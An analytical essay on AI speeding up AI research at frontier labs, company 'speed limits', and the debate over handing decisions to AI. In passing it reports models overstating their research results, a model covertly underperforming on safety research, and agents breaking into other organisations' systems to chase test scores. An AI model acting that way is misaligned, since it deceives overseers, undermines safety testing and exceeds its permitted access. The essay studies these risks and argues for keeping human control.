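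Google DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Yet its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless AI's contribution grew a lot in a few weeks or they are based on different measures.

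There is more outside evidence about Anthropic. A small METR team spent 11 weeks there, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, which is that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many tests. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

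The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and is 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Most of the tests also have clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other companies how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his post.

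Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were right and overall progress only doubled, then by Amdahl's law

1 / (h + (1 − h)/12) = 2, so h ≈ 0.45

where h is the share of the original work that AI did not speed up. It might include waiting for experiments to run and deciding what the results mean. But the 12 comes from informal polls about a recent model, while the doubling covers a whole year, so this is only a rough guide. The share can also shrink. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

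### Choosing the research and approving the model

AI has been much worse at finding new research ideas. Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence that they can invent one.

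This result covers only one method and a handful of models, so it can't show how AI would do across a whole research programme. It fits what METR found inside Anthropic, where people remained in control and used AI mostly as a research assistant. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

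The overstated write-ups are a problem even while people choose the research. A research director who reads 50 summaries a week and has time to repeat only two of the experiments will pick next month's projects mostly based on the summaries. If AI systems wrote them, those systems have some influence over which projects are chosen, even though the director makes the decision.

People also still approve releases. Anthropic's leaders recently paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones. But they have to rely on safety tests that AI increasingly helps to write and run. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that one of the company's models did worse work on safety research without saying so.

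A company's own judgement may also be too favourable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that the public version of Anthropic's report understated the acceleration. METR also depends on AI companies, which give it access and free use of their models. It depends on them less than a paid consultant would, because it is funded by donations and takes no payment for these assessments.

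### Limits that companies set themselves

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make future models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait.

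Suppose a company finishes a new model every eight weeks, and research runs at speed 2 with the newest model. The effect of waiting to use a new model depends on how much slower research runs with the previous one.

| Wait | Average speed if the previous model gives 1.8 | Average speed if the previous model gives 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| 14 days | 1.95 | 1.75 |
| 60 days | About 1.8 | About 1 |

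A wait slows research a lot only if each model is far better at research than the last, which is the runaway case that Amodei wants to prevent. So the rule has a sensible form, but 14 days is short. The wait also improves safety only if people use it to examine the new model.

Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and says this let staff find and fix over 18,000 security issues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

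Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when training starts. The 14-day rule exempts work on safety and security, and the company decides which work counts. For instance, an improvement that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could be described as safety work or as ordinary development. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and they might be able to check such cases.

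Microsoft has drafted rules for how its models should behave. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026), ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This is the right instruction for agents like those that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 while chasing test scores. But as of September, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development only from 2027. The code will remain a goal until tests show that models follow it under pressure.

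OpenAI wants to limit capability itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, may become relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that the limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

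perplexity = 1 / (typical probability the model gave to the word that came next)

A model that typically gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore stay within the limit while better software around it made it a far more capable agent.

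According to Diario TI, the main difference between the two companies' plans is that OpenAI relies on standards agreed among companies, while Amodei wants a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release. OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei's plan covers more of these points, though it is only an outline.

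### The silent consensus

The handover dispute began with a lecture at Harvard on 22 October. A handover is a deliberate transfer of decision-making power from people to AI systems. Dean Ball argues in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from the lecture, that many people who build AI expect human primacy over the world to end but rarely say so openly.

Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts, allocate its capital and run its factories, all better than rivals whose staff work with AI. If people only slow the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to stop intervening. If this happened throughout the economy, people would lose control much as the argument for gradual disempowerment predicts, though they might live very well if the AI systems cared about them.

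According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, Ball told the audience that people should find this outcome outrageous. He called his attitude "human chauvinism": AI systems may join the conversation about how the world should go, but it should remain a human one.

Ball's evidence for a consensus is mostly what he has heard from people in the industry. The consensus he describes also combines expecting a handover with wanting one, and someone can expect it without wanting it. Ball accepts this, and told Axios that people who hold the view don't always think a handover would be good.

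People familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions told Mills (2026) that some employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills's Axios report, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published on 25 November, also cited Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

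Anonymous accounts of "some employees" don't show how common the view is at Anthropic, or that the company plans to act on it. A spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Rival executives had already taken the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with" a handover of society to AI. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that Altman, in an early November post, opposed a future where people perform tasks that AI systems consider worthy of reward. Amodei had described a similar economy as one possible future in a 2024 essay.

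### Governing and completing tasks

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wants to surrender human free will to AI, in a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Being Against Handoverism*. Amodei wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it decides better or faster than democracy. He thinks that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and that the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

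He then distinguished running the world from completing tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole program. He supports giving AI much of this work because it would save many lives, though he accepts that doing so may put people out of work or be unwise in some areas.

The distinction is clear in his examples but harder to draw in office work. Calculating what someone owes a welfare agency is a task, yet under Robodebt a program that did only this caused people who owed nothing to lose money. Drafting the specification for a road contract is also a task, but the specification can determine who wins. A legislature could keep all its powers while AI systems completed thousands of tasks that together determined what its laws meant in practice. Asking who decides, who can stop the system in time and who can take the power back would identify more of these cases than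 asking whether AI is "governing".

Building the next AI system is the hardest case for the distinction. Amodei lists writing and testing software among ordinary tasks, but here that work shapes every later system. He makes an exception for it. He wants limits on AI's role in building its successors, and says Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

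### What the speakers stand to gain

Most of the people in this dispute work for companies that compete with one another.

| Speaker | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball | Opposes a handover | Heads OpenAI's strategic futures team, though he writes that the views are his own |
| Dario Amodei | Opposes AI government, supports AI doing larger tasks | Runs Anthropic, which sells such AI and joined the stock market on 19 November |
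| Sam Altman | Wants limits on superintelligence | Runs OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, which proposed its own measure for the limits |
| Alexandr Wang | Opposes a handover | Leads AI at Meta, another rival |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Thinks no company has a workable alternative | Writes a newsletter that depends on interest in AI |

Mills reports that some AI leaders privately worry that talk of handing over decisions feeds a public backlash. Saying that people should stay in charge is therefore good for business, and a company can say it without giving anything up. OpenAI did give something up in September, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models at what it called a real competitive cost, but it did so after its agents attacked another company.

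Amodei's incentives are also mixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that Anthropic can improve the industry's behaviour by setting an example, because job candidates and customers then expect the same of its rivals. He concedes that this works better if Anthropic leads the field, and that leading also speeds the field up. His argument could well be true, but it also suits Anthropic's financial interests, because the company makes more money by leading.

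### Better results and lives saved

People who favour handing more control to AI usually start their argument with self-driving cars. Suppose a country's human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, and self-driving cars would kill 200. Keeping people at the wheel would then mean 800 more deaths a year, which would need a very good reason. As Mills describes their thinking, they extend this argument to disease and disasters, and consider it irrational or even unethical to refuse to hand over control once AI is demonstrably better than any person at preventing deaths.

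This argument is strong for cars because everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better, millions of journeys provide evidence before everyone switches, and a regulator can take a faulty model off the road. Few of these conditions hold for governing a country. People disagree about what a good result is, and often need a political process to reach a compromise. A country also can't test many governments at once and keep the one that performs best.

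In *These Parchment Barriers*, Ball takes the opposite position, that no amount of scientific discovery or economic growth is worth losing long-run individual autonomy. The choice is rarely as harsh as giving up a cure for a child's cancer, because an AI system can design the drug while people decide how to test it, whether to approve it and who pays. The conflict is more direct when waiting for people to decide would cause deaths, as it might in an epidemic. Even then, a legislature could delegate a particular decision to AI for six months and require a vote to renew the delegation.

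Democracies already delegate to people whom nobody elected, such as judges and central bankers, so self-government doesn't require voters to decide everything. But a legislature can change a central bank's mandate, and many economists outside the bank can tell when it has made a mistake. Delegating to an AI system would be similar only if a legislature could still change the system's mandate and outside experts could still tell when it had made a mistake.

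### Errors that nobody can correct

The possibility of reversing a handover matters because people may be wrong about the AI. Suppose a handover would bring 100 units of benefit a year for 50 years if it went well, and 100 units of harm a year if it went badly, and that the chance of its going badly is 10%. If people can never reverse it, the expected result is

0.9 × 5,000 − 0.1 × 5,000 = 4,000

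If they can reverse it after one bad year, the result is

0.9 × 5,000 − 0.1 × 100 = 4,490

With these numbers, keeping the ability to reverse course is worthwhile even if human oversight reduces the benefits by a tenth. If the chance of failure were 1%, that ability would be worth only about a hundredth of the benefits.

The argument that AI needs oversight because it makes mistakes weakens as AI becomes more reliable, and someone who trusts a system completely will see oversight as waste. Much then depends on who estimates the reliability, which today is mostly the company selling the system, using tests that AI may have helped to write. People also have to recognise a bad year while it is happening, which gets harder once AI systems produce the statistics and the advice.

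Amodei's argument from legitimacy doesn't depend on these probabilities, because people would lose the right to choose differently even if the AI made no mistakes. The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein tests this intuition in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a Bulgarian translation of one of his columns. He asks Americans to imagine a button that would make them richer than ever, with new medicines and cheap energy, but would also make China far more powerful than the United States. They could never regain control. Klein thinks the future many AI developers hope for is a more extreme version of this bargain, with AI in China's place.

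The comparison probably makes the bargain look worse than it is, since a foreign government has its own interests, while developers hope to build AI that serves its users. But it shows that many people value control separately from wealth. Someone who would refuse the button even if China's goodwill were guaranteed has the same reason to refuse a well-behaved AI.

### Does anyone have an alternative?

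Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies and their leaders know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan for superintelligence. He thinks every alternative would either involve something worse or soon fail, except not building superintelligent AI at all.

He discusses one serious attempt, by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has worked at OpenAI. Barak wants people to use trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others, and to keep untrustworthy ones too weak to endanger the world. The plan requires a cap on the rate of progress, but Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. OpenAI's proposed limits have a similar gap. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* covers an interview in which Brockman added that models may become harder to monitor as they do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

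Mowshowitz's criticism of the published plans is persuasive, because none of them explains how people would stay in control of systems they couldn't understand. But that doesn't prove no plan is possible, and several of these proposals are only weeks old. His claim also concerns superintelligence, whereas a bank or a ministry using present-day AI has workable alternatives to handing over control, such as spending limits, independent checks and staff who can do the work themselves.

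Refusing to build superintelligence has some political support. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first. This objection applies to a ban in one country, so supporters of a ban need an agreement that covers rival countries and a way to check that everyone keeps it.

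Stricter control could also put power in too few hands. According to The Harvard Salient, Ball considered in a lecture whether to restrict information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry. The reviewer objected that this could create a monopoly that included Ball's own employer.

### Returning the research to people

People at AI companies can still stop training and decide whether the next model gets built. OpenAI paused training in September, and Anthropic moved a training run to January. Competition makes it hard for one company to stop alone, which is why both companies want rules that cover their rivals.

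It would be harder to go back to doing the research without AI. If the employees' estimate of a twelvefold gain were right, 1,200 researchers working without AI would get as much done as 100 do with it. The company's researchers could still work without AI today because most of them learned the work before these tools existed. But their skills could fade, like those of the operators who supervise Google's cooling, and the company may come to depend on code that no employee has read. To find out how far this has gone, the company could have a small team repeat one recent result each quarter without AI and record which steps nobody could do.
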